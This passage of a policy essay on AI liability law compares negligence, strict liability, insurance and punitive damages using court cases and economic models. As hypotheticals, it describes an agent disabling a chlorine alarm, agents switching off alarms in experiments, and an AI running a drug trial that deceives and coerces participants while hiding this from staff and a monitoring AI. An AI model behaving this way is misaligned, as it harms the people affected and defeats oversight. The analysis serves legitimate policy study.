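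The company's own opinion matters under negligence too. If it agrees with the sceptic, it expects being found negligent to cost it an average of $1 million a year if it could pay in full, but only $50,000 a year because it has just $50 billion to lose. It will therefore skip the $40 million precaution even if it is certain that a court would call this negligent. The next table shows how likely the company must think the disaster is before it buys the precaution.

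| | If the company could pay in full | With $50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence, if it expects the court to require the precaution | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Strict liability | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 625 |

Under strict liability, the company rather than the court decides which expert to believe. A company that agrees with the sceptic skips the precaution under either rule. A company with only $50 billion also skips it under strict liability if it agrees with the pessimist.

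With full insurance, the company's decision would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own. If the insurer put the chance at 1 in 1,000, its fair premium (just enough to cover expected payouts) would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. The company would save a net $460 million by taking the precaution, even if it thought the insurer's estimate was absurd. If the insurer agreed with the sceptic, the precaution would reduce the premium by only $0.5 million and the company would skip it.

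No insurer sells $1 trillion of cover, though. If the odds of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the precaution would reduce the fair premium on a $10 billion policy, about the largest Weil knew of, from $10 million to $5 million. Even if the company also counted the $25 million it would save by protecting its own $50 billion, the combined $30 million would not cover the cost of the precaution.

### What strict liability would cost a sceptic

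A company that thinks catastrophe is almost impossible might seem to have little reason to oppose strict liability for it. If the annual chance is 1 in 1,000,000, even a company that could pay the full $1 trillion would expect to pay only $1 million a year. If it fights the law much harder than that figure justifies, one might suspect it privately thinks the risk is larger.

But the company may worry more about mistaken court rulings than about its own models. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a court will wrongly blame it for someone else's catastrophe and take its $50 billion. That adds $5 million a year to its expected costs, a hundred times what it expects to lose from disasters it causes. A negligence standard would protect it more, because the court would also have to find that it had been careless.

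Legal fees are another cost that doesn't fall when the risk of catastrophe falls, because a company that wins every case still pays its lawyers. These fees matter more under Aguirre's proposal, which covers any harm, than under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which covers only catastrophes.

Compulsory insurance would cost the sceptic most, because the insurer would set the price according to its own beliefs. An insurer that found both experts equally credible would put the chance at about 1 in 2,000 and charge about $500 million a year for full cover. The company would value that cover at $1 million.

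The insurer would probably also charge extra for not knowing the odds. Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, gives an approximate formula for what a person would pay to avoid such ambiguity:

ambiguity premium = ½ × θ × σ² × L²

Here L is the loss, θ measures how much the person dislikes ambiguity, and σ² is the variance of their beliefs about the probability, which grows as the plausible estimates diverge. If an insurer dislikes ambiguity in the same way, doubling the loss doubles its fair premium but quadruples the ambiguity charge. The formula is a local approximation, so it can't be used to price a trillion-dollar policy, but it helps explain why nuclear insurers offered so little cover in 1957. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may be unable to cover the largest AI risks.

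A company that is sceptical of catastrophic risk can reasonably object to being forced to buy insurance at a price set by someone more pessimistic. The objection is weaker if the law lets the company bear its own risk instead of buying insurance, covers only catastrophes, and requires solid proof that the company's model caused the harm.

### What models of ambiguity predict

Economists have built several models of how liability works when the odds are unknown. Different rules come out best in different models, largely because the models differ in who is assumed to be uncertain.

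Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, considered an injurer that lacks confidence in its estimate of the accident risk. A pessimistic injurer takes more care as ambiguity increases, and an optimistic one takes less. He found that neither strict liability nor negligence is generally efficient, but that negligence is less sensitive to ambiguity. Under strict liability, the injurer has to work out exactly how much care to take, so any distortion in its beliefs changes its level of care, whereas under negligence it only has to decide whether to meet the court's standard.

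Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, extended the analysis to accidents that victims can also help to prevent. In their model, an injurer facing strict liability gives an accident this much weight:

δα + (1 − δ)π

Suppose a company's best estimate of the probability of an accident, π, is 1 in 1,000, and its lack of confidence in that estimate, δ, is 1 per cent. Its pessimism, α, runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. A complete optimist treats the probability as 1 per cent lower than its estimate, which hardly matters. A complete pessimist treats it as about 11 times the estimate and may spend far too much on care. For rare disasters, slight doubts therefore lead to too much care much more easily than to too little. But Chakravarty and Kelsey also cite experiments in which people were most likely to favour ambiguous options when they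 faced losses or very unlikely events, so some companies may be seriously optimistic about accidents.

In Chakravarty and Kelsey's examples, negligence works well with optimistic injurers. When the chance of an accident is 25 per cent, even a complete optimist meets the court's standard unless δ is above about 94 per cent. They conclude that negligence is likely to do better than strict liability unless the injurer is very optimistic.

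Their result depends on the court knowing how much care is right, though they grant that there is a case for modelling the court as uncertain too. Experts disagree about how much care is right for AI, so the main advantage that negligence has in this model may not exist there. Care is also cheap compared with the harm in their example. The sceptical company would skip the $40 million precaution under negligence because it thinks the precaution costs 80 times what it is worth.

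Other models treat dislike of ambiguity as reasonable, and the question becomes who should bear the ambiguity. Franzoni (2017), in *Liability law under scientific uncertainty*, found that strict liability is better than negligence if the injurer minds uncertainty less than the victims do and can estimate the probability of harm more precisely. A large AI developer may well meet both conditions. But he also found that negligence is better if the harm falls on a very large number of victims, however much they dislike uncertainty.

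The number of victims matters because, in the formula above, the ambiguity premium rises with the square of the loss. If a company and its victims dislike ambiguity equally and have the same beliefs, a company that bears $1 trillion suffers a million times the total ambiguity cost of a million victims who bear $1 million each. An AI catastrophe would have many victims, so this reasoning favours negligence. But it fits financial losses much better than deaths, since nobody can bear a small share of a death.

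In these models, the two sides may differ in confidence but roughly agree on the average probability. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, instead assumes that the injurer and the victims hold different but reasonable estimates, and that neither can persuade the other. Under strict liability, the injurer's beliefs mainly determine how much care it takes. Franzoni thinks courts applying negligence should set the standard of care by the victims' beliefs, because victims bear the loss when the injurer has met that standard.

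He found that strict liability is better if the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victims do, given the care that negligence would produce, and that negligence is better if the injurer thinks harm is more likely, given the care that strict liability would produce. In both cases, whoever thinks the loss less likely should bear it, because they will expect it to cost them less.

This is the closest thing to a formal version of Weil's argument, and the $40 million precaution shows what is wrong with it. Suppose the company agrees with the sceptic, the public agrees with the pessimist, and the company could pay $1 trillion in damages. To meet a negligence standard based on the public's beliefs, the company would spend $40 million a year on the precaution, and the public would still expect to lose $500 million a year. Under strict liability, the company skips the precaution and expects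 to pay $1 million a year, while the public expects full compensation. Each side prefers strict liability by its own estimate. But if the public is right, skipping the precaution raises the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Franzoni found that strict liability leads to more care if the injurer thinks both that the risk is smaller and that precautions are more effective than the victims do. That finding doesn't apply here, because a company that thinks the whole risk is tiny also thinks a precaution can prevent very little. He recommends damages above the actual harm when injurers are more optimistic than victims, but damages would have to exceed $80 trillion to make this company buy the precaution.

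Franzoni also considers the worry that an arrangement both sides like may be only a bet, as when two litigants refuse to settle because each expects to win. He answers that moving from negligence to strict liability with ordinary damages passes a stricter test, because both sides could gain even if they shared the injurer's estimate of the risk. This does little to reassure anyone who thinks that estimate is wrong. He also suggests that consumers might reasonably be sceptical of new AI products, and that strict liability with extra damages could benefit both them and the industry. I find this convincing when the harm is a shopkeeper's lost data, which money can replace, but not when it is a pandemic.

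Ambiguity about the size of the harm may matter less for the choice of rule. Mondello (2013), in *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories*, found that both rules lead to the same suboptimal level of care when the court agrees with the regulator.

### The most confident company goes furthest

If each company acts on its own estimate of the danger, the one that underestimates it most will take the biggest risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

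Suppose ten companies could each release a similar model. A release would earn $500 million and cause $1 billion of expected harm, which the company would have to pay for. The companies' estimates of the harm are correct on average, but one company estimates only $300 million, so it releases its model while the other nine hold back. With more companies, the lowest estimate would probably be further from the truth.

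Weil accepted a version of this criticism when Filan raised it. His example was Meta, where Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, didn't really believe in extinction risk and so wouldn't worry much about liability for it. Weil's answer is to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital could not release its model.

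Insurers would probably be more cautious than an enthusiastic developer, since avoiding bad risks is their business. But a developer can ask ten insurers for quotes, and the cheapest may come from the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer that underprices car accidents finds out within a year or two, but one that underprices a 1 in 1,000 disaster could collect premiums for decades without discovering its mistake.

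Van der Merwe and colleagues would instead require every company that develops sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions, whatever the company thinks of the risk. Officials would then have to agree on what to require, which is the difficulty Weil wanted to avoid. But they would only need to agree on a minimum, and could rely on liability to encourage further precautions.

### When the first failure is the last

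Payment after a catastrophe is useless if nobody is left to collect it. In the interview with Filan, Weil imagines a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a one in a million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The company's expected gain is only $50 billion, so the gamble is bad unless other people benefit by more than $30 billion. It would still look excellent to the company, even if the company were liable for extinction.

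Weil would therefore use punitive damages to charge companies for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He concedes that this fails if such accidents are unlikely, because companies and their insurers could then expect never to pay. It also fails if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 support him up to a point, since they show that companies can lose control of a system on a small scale before a catastrophe. They are much less informative about engineered pandemics, where the first successful attack might be the catastrophe. Without smaller accidents, the argument that liability deals well with disagreement also fails, because courts would not see any earlier harm that helped to show who was right.

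As Weil acknowledges, no system of payment can deal with a model that looks safe on all the available evidence and then kills everyone. He thinks only an outright ban on building such systems could prevent this. A ban would require far more agreement about the risk than strict liability does.

### Unsettled norms and inexpert judges

Frazier (2025), in *Preempting Fragmentation*, warns that a patchwork of premature state rules could stall US AI innovation, and he supports a federal moratorium on state AI laws. According to Weil, Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law, because social norms about AI are still forming and judges and state governments lack the expertise to enforce liability consistently.

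Unsettled norms are mostly a problem for negligence, because courts look at what developers normally do when deciding what a reasonable developer would have done. Weil argues that strict liability is easier to apply in a highly technical field because courts don't have to make that decision.

Judges and juries would still have to decide whether a model caused the harm, which can be just as technical. Expert witnesses could help, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. Weil thinks juries can make large errors without distorting companies' incentives, provided the errors aren't biased in one direction. That is plausible for a company that faces hundreds of verdicts, but less plausible when a single mistaken verdict could bankrupt the company before it could benefit from mistakes in its favour.

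Weil answers the objection about a patchwork of state laws by arguing that strict liability has no compliance rules that could vary from state to state. A company can build one model, make it as safe as it thinks worthwhile, and pay for the harm it causes anywhere. The company would indeed not need to build a different model for each state, but the amount it owed would still depend on which states adopted strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over liability for misuse of AI, as they have over whether gun makers should pay for mass shootings.

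Weil also warned that a moratorium would leave AI without legal accountability. The International Center for Law & Economics answers in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* that ordinary negligence and product liability law would still apply. That weakens Weil's warning, but it is hard to reconcile with Frazier's objection that norms are too unsettled for courts to apply tort law to AI. A moratorium would leave victims with negligence claims, and negligence is the rule that depends most on those norms.

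Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, objects to singling out AI at all, partly because special penalties favour rich companies over start-ups and non-profits. That reason is stronger against liability for everyone who uses AI than against a law that covers only the few companies able to train frontier models.

### Main tool or gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. A victim whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Election interference and a polluted information environment rarely cause injuries that courts compensate. But Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law as a supplement even under a good regulator, because courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry will find it harder to influence courts in many states than a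 single agency.

Weil would put liability at the centre because he thinks the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Economists often recommend a tax in such cases, and a carbon tax works because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage. A tax is harder to set for AI because two models of the same size can carry very different risks, and nobody can yet measure the difference before release. Weil describes liability as a "misalignment tax", which he hopes will exceed the extra cost of building a system that does what people intend.

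Weil also rejects nuclear law as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so it is reasonable to cap the owner's liability. They don't know how to make the most capable AI systems safe, so he thinks developers should bear as much of the risk as possible. But Congress didn't know how to make reactors safe either when it capped nuclear liability in 1957.

The two positions overlap a good deal in practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues oppose broad immunity for AI companies. Weil accepts safety rules as long as they don't replace lawsuits, and he thinks that openly released models and theft by foreign governments may require direct regulation.

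Disagreement is a good reason to prefer strict liability to detailed rules if a developer that misjudges the risk can pay for the harm it causes. If it can't, compulsory precautions have the advantage of also binding developers that think the risk is low, although a government that imposes expensive precautions has to take a side on how likely a catastrophe is.

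## How courts decide when experts are divided

Courts have long decided cases in which experts disagree, and they don't wait for a consensus. Their rules about whose opinion counts differ between negligence and product liability, so a victim can win with a minority expert's warning under one rule when the same warning would be little help under another.

### What a careful company should have known

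Under negligence, a company has to guard only against harm it could reasonably have foreseen, and courts judge that by what people knew at the time. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men lost the use of their legs after minor operations in 1947. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A textbook warned of the danger in 1951. Lord Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the men lost their case because nobody could have been expected to know of the danger in 1947.

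AI companies will rarely be that ignorant, because somebody has usually predicted the kind of accident in question. A court then has to decide how seriously a careful company would have taken the prediction. Two appeals about one fire in Sydney Harbour in 1951 show how much can depend on the evidence. The ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil, which caught fire after drifting to a wharf where men were welding. When the wharf's owner sued, the trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, and the owner eventually lost. The owners of two damaged ships then sued with different evidence, and their judge found that a fire was possible but very unlikely. The Privy Council in London ruled in 1966 that this was enough for liability, because a sensible engineer would not ignore even a small risk of a serious fire when preventing it was easy and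 cost nothing.

A warning from a minority of experts can establish negligence if the precaution is cheap. If the precaution is expensive, the court has to apply the Hand formula and estimate, at least roughly, how likely the harm was.

Companies often defend themselves by showing that they followed industry custom. American courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios then, though a radio cost very little compared with a cargo of coal. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, remarking that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

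Kierans and colleagues apply this case to AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and its guidance for generative AI suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues argue that a court could treat having such a plan as reasonable care even if most developers don't have one, and that many developers may already be in breach of their duty of care. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes too far because companies are free to apply the framework as they see fit, and a victim would still have to prove that a plan to halt would have prevented the harm.

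### When one school of opinion is enough

Following accepted practice protects doctors from liability more than it protects tugboat owners. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient fractured both hip sockets during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Some specialists always used relaxants, while others thought the drugs carried their own risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent merely because other doctors disagree, and the hospital won.

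The House of Lords limited this rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A judge may reject a body of expert opinion that has no logical basis, for example because the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected this to be rare, and the patient in that case lost too.

If courts extended the *Bolam* rule to AI developers, divided opinion would protect almost any release, because a developer could nearly always find respectable researchers who had thought its model safe enough. Under *Bolitho*, victims would then have to show that those researchers' reasoning was illogical. They might succeed if the researchers had considered only how likely a disaster was and not how large it could be.

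There are good reasons not to extend the courts' deference to medical opinion to AI developers. A doctor usually chooses between risks on behalf of a patient who stands to benefit, whereas a developer also imposes risks on strangers. Even for doctors, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that professional opinion doesn't settle which risks a patient should hear about, because deciding which risks to run is not purely a medical question. Deciding how much danger a town should accept from an AI agent is not purely a technical question either. The ordinary rule for businesses is closer to *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that a company can be negligent even when it follows industry custom.

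### What the public is entitled to expect

Expert disagreement matters a great deal under the risk-utility test in American product liability, which compares a design with safer alternatives. A victim usually needs an expert to describe a better design and show that it would have worked. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that for complex AI systems this burden can be huge and sometimes impossible to meet. Izquierdo Grau gives the example of a self-driving car in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*. The car would be defective under this test if another system on the market could have avoided the crash at a lower cost. But if no developer knows how to prevent a certain failure, victims have no better design to point to, so the test is least useful to victims of the failures that worry experts most.

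European courts ask whether a product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, so what ordinary people know can decide the case. A 2001 English judgment, *A v National Blood Authority*, quoted at length in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, concerned patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions. About one bag of blood in 100 carried the virus. Doctors knew this but told only patients who asked, and patients rarely did. The judge, Mr Justice Burton, found that the public neither knew about the risk nor accepted it, and held that the infected blood was defective. According to CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, he refused to take into account that the risk was unavoidable.

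An Amsterdam court had reasoned similarly in 1999 about a patient infected with HIV. The blood service put the chance of infection at one in a million and had followed all official guidance. The court held that people were still entitled to expect blood free of HIV, because the remaining risk was not general knowledge.

In both cases, the gap between what experts knew and what the public believed helped the victims. Their claims would have been weaker if everyone had known and accepted the risks of transfusions, as they do with alcohol and tobacco. This is hard to reconcile with the view that strict liability for AI must wait until the public recognises the danger. Under the consumer-expectations test, a developer could cite polls in which most people say they fear AI to argue that nobody expected its model to be safe.

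That argument should have little success, because courts consider what people are *entitled* to expect, and people can fear a danger without accepting it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI may destroy humanity can still insist that the software at the local waterworks keep the water safe. Izquierdo Grau thinks the public expects particularly high safety from AI because the technology can endanger lives.

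### One dissenting scientist

European producers can also use the development-risk defence, which frees them from liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge, when they put the product on the market, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to the debate over thalidomide, a drug German doctors prescribed for nausea in pregnancy, which caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. The European Commission's first draft of a product liability law, in 1976, made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, while the European Parliament wanted to exempt such defects from liability. The law that passed in 1985 included the defence but let each country drop it.

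The Commission later sued Britain for making the defence too easy. The British statute referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", which the Commission read as a negligence test. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice set out a much stricter test. The producer must prove that the defect could not have been discovered even with the most advanced knowledge anywhere, regardless of its industry's normal practice or what the company itself knew. That knowledge counts only if it was accessible at the time.

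The Commission still lost because it had not shown that British courts would misread the statute. It cited no British judgment that had done so, and the statute required judges to follow the European law. BIICL's *Commission v UK*, a case summary, comments that the Commission would have been wiser to wait for a British ruling.

The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had written that if even one isolated scientist has said the product may be dangerous, "the manufacturer is no longer faced with an unforeseeable risk". He reasoned that such opinions sometimes become the accepted view. He made an exception for research that could not realistically have reached the producer, such as a paper published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. The court did not expressly adopt his remark about the isolated opinion, but Burton treated it as the law. Burton thought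 unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory would be a better modern example of inaccessible knowledge.

Here, one accessible expert on the other side can be enough for the defendant to lose, whereas under *Bolam* the support of one respectable group of experts can be enough for it to win.

One worry is that someone has predicted almost every possible AI failure. According to a note on Mondaq, online search and translation have nearly eliminated the "Manchurian excuse" that relevant research was published in an obscure journal or a foreign language, but producers now face large numbers of unreliable papers. A search for measles and encephalitis that would have found a few hundred papers in 2000 later returned tens of thousands. A producer can hardly check every one, and the Advocate General did not explain how good an isolated opinion has to be. A court would probably want more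 than speculation, since the defence concerns scientific *knowledge* of a defect.

Judges also disagree about how specific the knowledge must be. In the hepatitis case, the defence failed because people in the field knew that some blood was infected, even though they couldn't identify the infected bags. Germany's highest civil court also rejected the defence after a mineral water bottle exploded because of a hairline crack that seven inspections had missed. But the Amsterdam court accepted the defence for the undetectable HIV infection, so the patient lost after all.

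An AI developer would prefer the Dutch approach, because it could argue that nobody could have found the particular flaw among a model's billions of parameters. Izquierdo Grau answers that unpredictability is a known feature of any product containing AI, so harm from it is not an unknown risk. If courts accepted that without qualification, the defence would hardly ever apply to AI. Courts might do better to ask whether anyone had identified the *kind* of failure, such as an agent disabling an alarm, rather than merely observed that AI can surprise people.

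### Software under the new European directive

The 1985 law did not mention software. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The directive keeps the development-risk defence, but the relevant period can continue after release while the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer that hosts a model and keeps updating it probably still controls it, so it could lose the defence because of a paper published six months after launch.

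Countries may keep their existing exceptions to the defence and add new ones for specific types of product, if these are proportionate and justified by the public interest. Under the old law, Spain had excluded medicines and food from the defence, and France and Germany had made exceptions relating to blood products and medicines. A country could now try to exclude AI as well. Izquierdo Grau, writing before the directive's adoption, favoured leaving that possibility open but warned that developers might have the defence in some countries and not in others.

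The wholesaler whose servers an agent wrecked could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for professional purposes.

Experts may also disagree about whether the product caused the injury. *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (2017) concerns a French patient who developed multiple sclerosis after hepatitis B vaccinations in 1998 and 1999. There was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease. The Court of Justice ruled later that year that European law lets a judge find causation without such consensus if there is serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing of the illness and the patient's medical history. But a country may not treat such facts as automatic proof.

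### Which experts an American jury hears

American courts once required something like consensus. Under a 1923 ruling, *Frye v. United States*, an expert could rely on a scientific technique only if it had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court abandoned this rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The judge now decides whether the expert's method is reliable, and general acceptance is only one consideration. Others include whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and how often it gives wrong answers. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use versions of the older rule.

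Under *Daubert*, courts can exclude experts with minority views as well as admit them. The families in *Daubert* eventually lost because an appeals court found their experts' methods unreliable. The side calling an expert has to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the standard.

An expert who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent would have trouble getting that forecast admitted as evidence. No one has tested such forecasts against a record of catastrophes, so they have no known error rate. An expert who had run an agent 1,000 times and watched it disable an alarm in 12 of those runs could get that result admitted much more easily. The developer's experts face the same problem with their forecasts, since one in a million is no easier to test than 10 per cent. But the victim has the burden of proof in an ordinary negligence case, so excluding both sides' forecasts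 tends to help the developer.

Once the judge has admitted the experts, the jury decides whom to believe. Jurors don't have to side with the majority of the profession, and they can accept part of what a witness says. They only have to find the victim's case more likely than not, which they can do even if they think the disaster itself was unlikely. For example, they might conclude that it had a one in 1,000 chance of happening and that a careful company would probably have guarded against it.

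Jurors will know that the disaster happened, which makes the expert who predicted it look wise. The judge can tell them to consider only what the developer could have known beforehand, but that instruction is hard to follow. Hindsight is a greater risk to developers under negligence than under strict liability, where what they could have foreseen matters less.

### A disaster that a minority predicted

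Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs pumps and chemical dosing for water companies. Two years earlier, three researchers published experiments in which similar agents sometimes switched off an alarm that kept interrupting their work. About one expert in ten thought this showed a real danger, while the rest blamed the artificial laboratory set-up. No developer changed its product. The agent then disables a chlorine alarm in a small town, and the resulting injuries cost $300 million. A separate alarm that the agent could not reach would have cost $100,000 and prevented the accident.

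| Rule | Does the minority's warning matter? | Likely winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Yes, if a careful developer would have acted on it | Victims, because the alarm was cheap |
| *Bolam*, if it applied | Very little, because most experts saw no danger | Developer |
| Risk-utility test | Yes, it makes the risk foreseeable | Victims, if an expert shows that the alarm would have worked |
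| Consumer-expectations test | Hardly at all | Victims |
| Development-risk defence | Yes, one accessible paper may defeat it | Victims |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Yes, as evidence for the judge, who decides the question | Uncertain |
| Strict liability by statute | No, if the harm is large enough for the statute to apply | Victims |

In a negligence case, suppose the minority of experts put the chance of such an accident at 1 in 100 and the majority at 1 in a million. A court that gave the minority a 10 per cent chance of being right would estimate the overall chance at about 1 in 1,000. The expected loss would then be $300,000, three times the price of the alarm, so the developer would be negligent not to install it.

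If the only effective precaution had been to delay the agent for a year at a cost of $50 million, the developer would have won, because even by the minority's estimate of the odds, the delay would have prevented only $3 million of expected harm. The victims would still win under the consumer-expectations test, because the high cost of protecting the water did not make it any safer.

Disagreement among experts rarely stops a court from deciding a case. It hurts victims' cases most when they must prove that the developer should have taken a costly precaution or that a better design existed.

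### Whether honesty about risk is expensive

In this example, the warning came from outside the company, but developers also publish warnings themselves. American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, though what a statement would prove depends on what kind of statement it is.

A system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests, can be specific. If the water agent's card listed three test runs out of 1,000 in which the agent switched off a monitor, the developer would struggle to argue that the accident was unforeseeable. But the card might also describe safeguards the developer had added, which would help show that the developer took care.

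Many developers also set danger thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold shows that the company considered a danger possible and thought it could do something about it. If a model crossed the threshold and the company didn't add the promised safeguards, that would be strong evidence of carelessness, although a company's internal rules don't set the legal standard of care. A documented finding that the model stayed below the threshold would help the defence if the testing was sound.

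General warnings prove less than specific ones. Leaders who signed the statement on extinction risk can't claim that nobody took this category of danger seriously, but their signatures don't show they knew this agent might disable a chlorine alarm.

A general warning in a developer's share-offering documents, such as a statement that its models "could cause serious harm", would add little to a victim's case. American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the material risks to its business, and lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. A detailed account of a known failure would add much more to the case. Omitting such an account could expose the company to claims from investors, so a developer can't always protect itself by saying less.

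When a developer is open about a risk, plaintiffs can more easily show that the harm was foreseeable, but the difference is often smaller than it might seem. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer *should* have known, so other people's publications count even if the defendant kept quiet. Silence helps even less under the European defence, where the court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere. Plaintiffs can also demand internal emails and test results during a lawsuit. A company that knew about a danger and hid it looks much worse than one that disclosed it, and may have to pay punitive damages.

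A cynical company is therefore safest if it doesn't investigate its models' risks, as Ramakrishnan fears. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and record these risks, treat doing so as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks. Under strict liability, a developer gains much less from ignorance because it has to pay for the harm whether or not it knew about the risk.

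American evidence law already removes a similar disincentive. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the victim generally can't use the improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective or that the company was careless. Without this rule, companies might put off repairs until the lawsuit ended. A legislature could give similar protection to safety tests done before an accident, but that protection would have to be narrower, because the tests may be the only evidence that the company knew what would happen.

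### Records a court could use

Kierans and colleagues propose that developers document their safety measures and every capability they discover, from before training until after release. Each major model would need a safety case that covered any abilities its developer hadn't expected. Developers would also record when they traded safety against other aims, and why. In the water case, such a record might show whether anyone had read the three researchers' paper, who decided against a separate alarm, and whether they thought it too expensive or unnecessary.

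The model for this is aviation, where software makers must keep records that let an inspector trace each requirement through to the finished code. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records would also protect responsible developers, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that documented good governance can reduce a nuclear company's exposure to liability. This is evidence of what professionals expect, not of how courts rule. Record-keeping can also become a formality. According to one study they cite, Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima engaged in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts despite its formal procedures.

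The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to give internal documentation to the European AI Office on request, but not to people suing them. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given some claimants access. Directive 2024/2853 provides some of this access. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

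Even complete records may not explain an accident. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots, and assumed that the defendant had handed over its documentation, training data and logs. An expert could still struggle to prove a fault or defect. These systems learn statistical patterns rather than causes, and they can fail when conditions differ slightly from their training, such as when a camera system is used in unfamiliar lighting. A log might show that the water agent switched off the alarm at 3 a.m. without showing why, or whether different training would have prevented this.

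Documentation therefore helps a court judge what the developer knew and did more than it helps explain what the model did. The directive also requires a court to presume a defect or a causal link when scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

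## Damages and insurance for harms too large to pay

A victim who proves every part of a claim still can't collect more than the defendant and its insurers have, which limits deterrence as well as compensation. Under either negligence or strict liability, for example, a company with $50 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster would not spend more than $50 million a year to remove the danger.

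Several proposals would charge the company before a disaster happens. Weil would increase the damages for smaller accidents to cover what the company could not pay after a disaster. Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurance start-up, has proposed collecting some of that sum through compulsory insurance premiums and the rest through a fee to the government.

### Punitive damages for near misses

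Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and a simpler AI that monitors it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue. The system's deployer could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way.

Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

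Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that the company could pay for, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of it.
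- EP is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the risk of an unpayable disaster. If halving the injury halves that risk, EP is 1. If halving the injury reduces the risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the harms the company could pay for.

Because damages are weighted by elasticity, most of the money goes to victims of the accidents that most resemble a catastrophe. Suppose half the patients fell ill because the system deceived them (an elasticity of 1) and half because it miscalculated doses (0.2). The total would still be $2 billion, but with an average elasticity of 0.6, each deceived patient would receive about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million.

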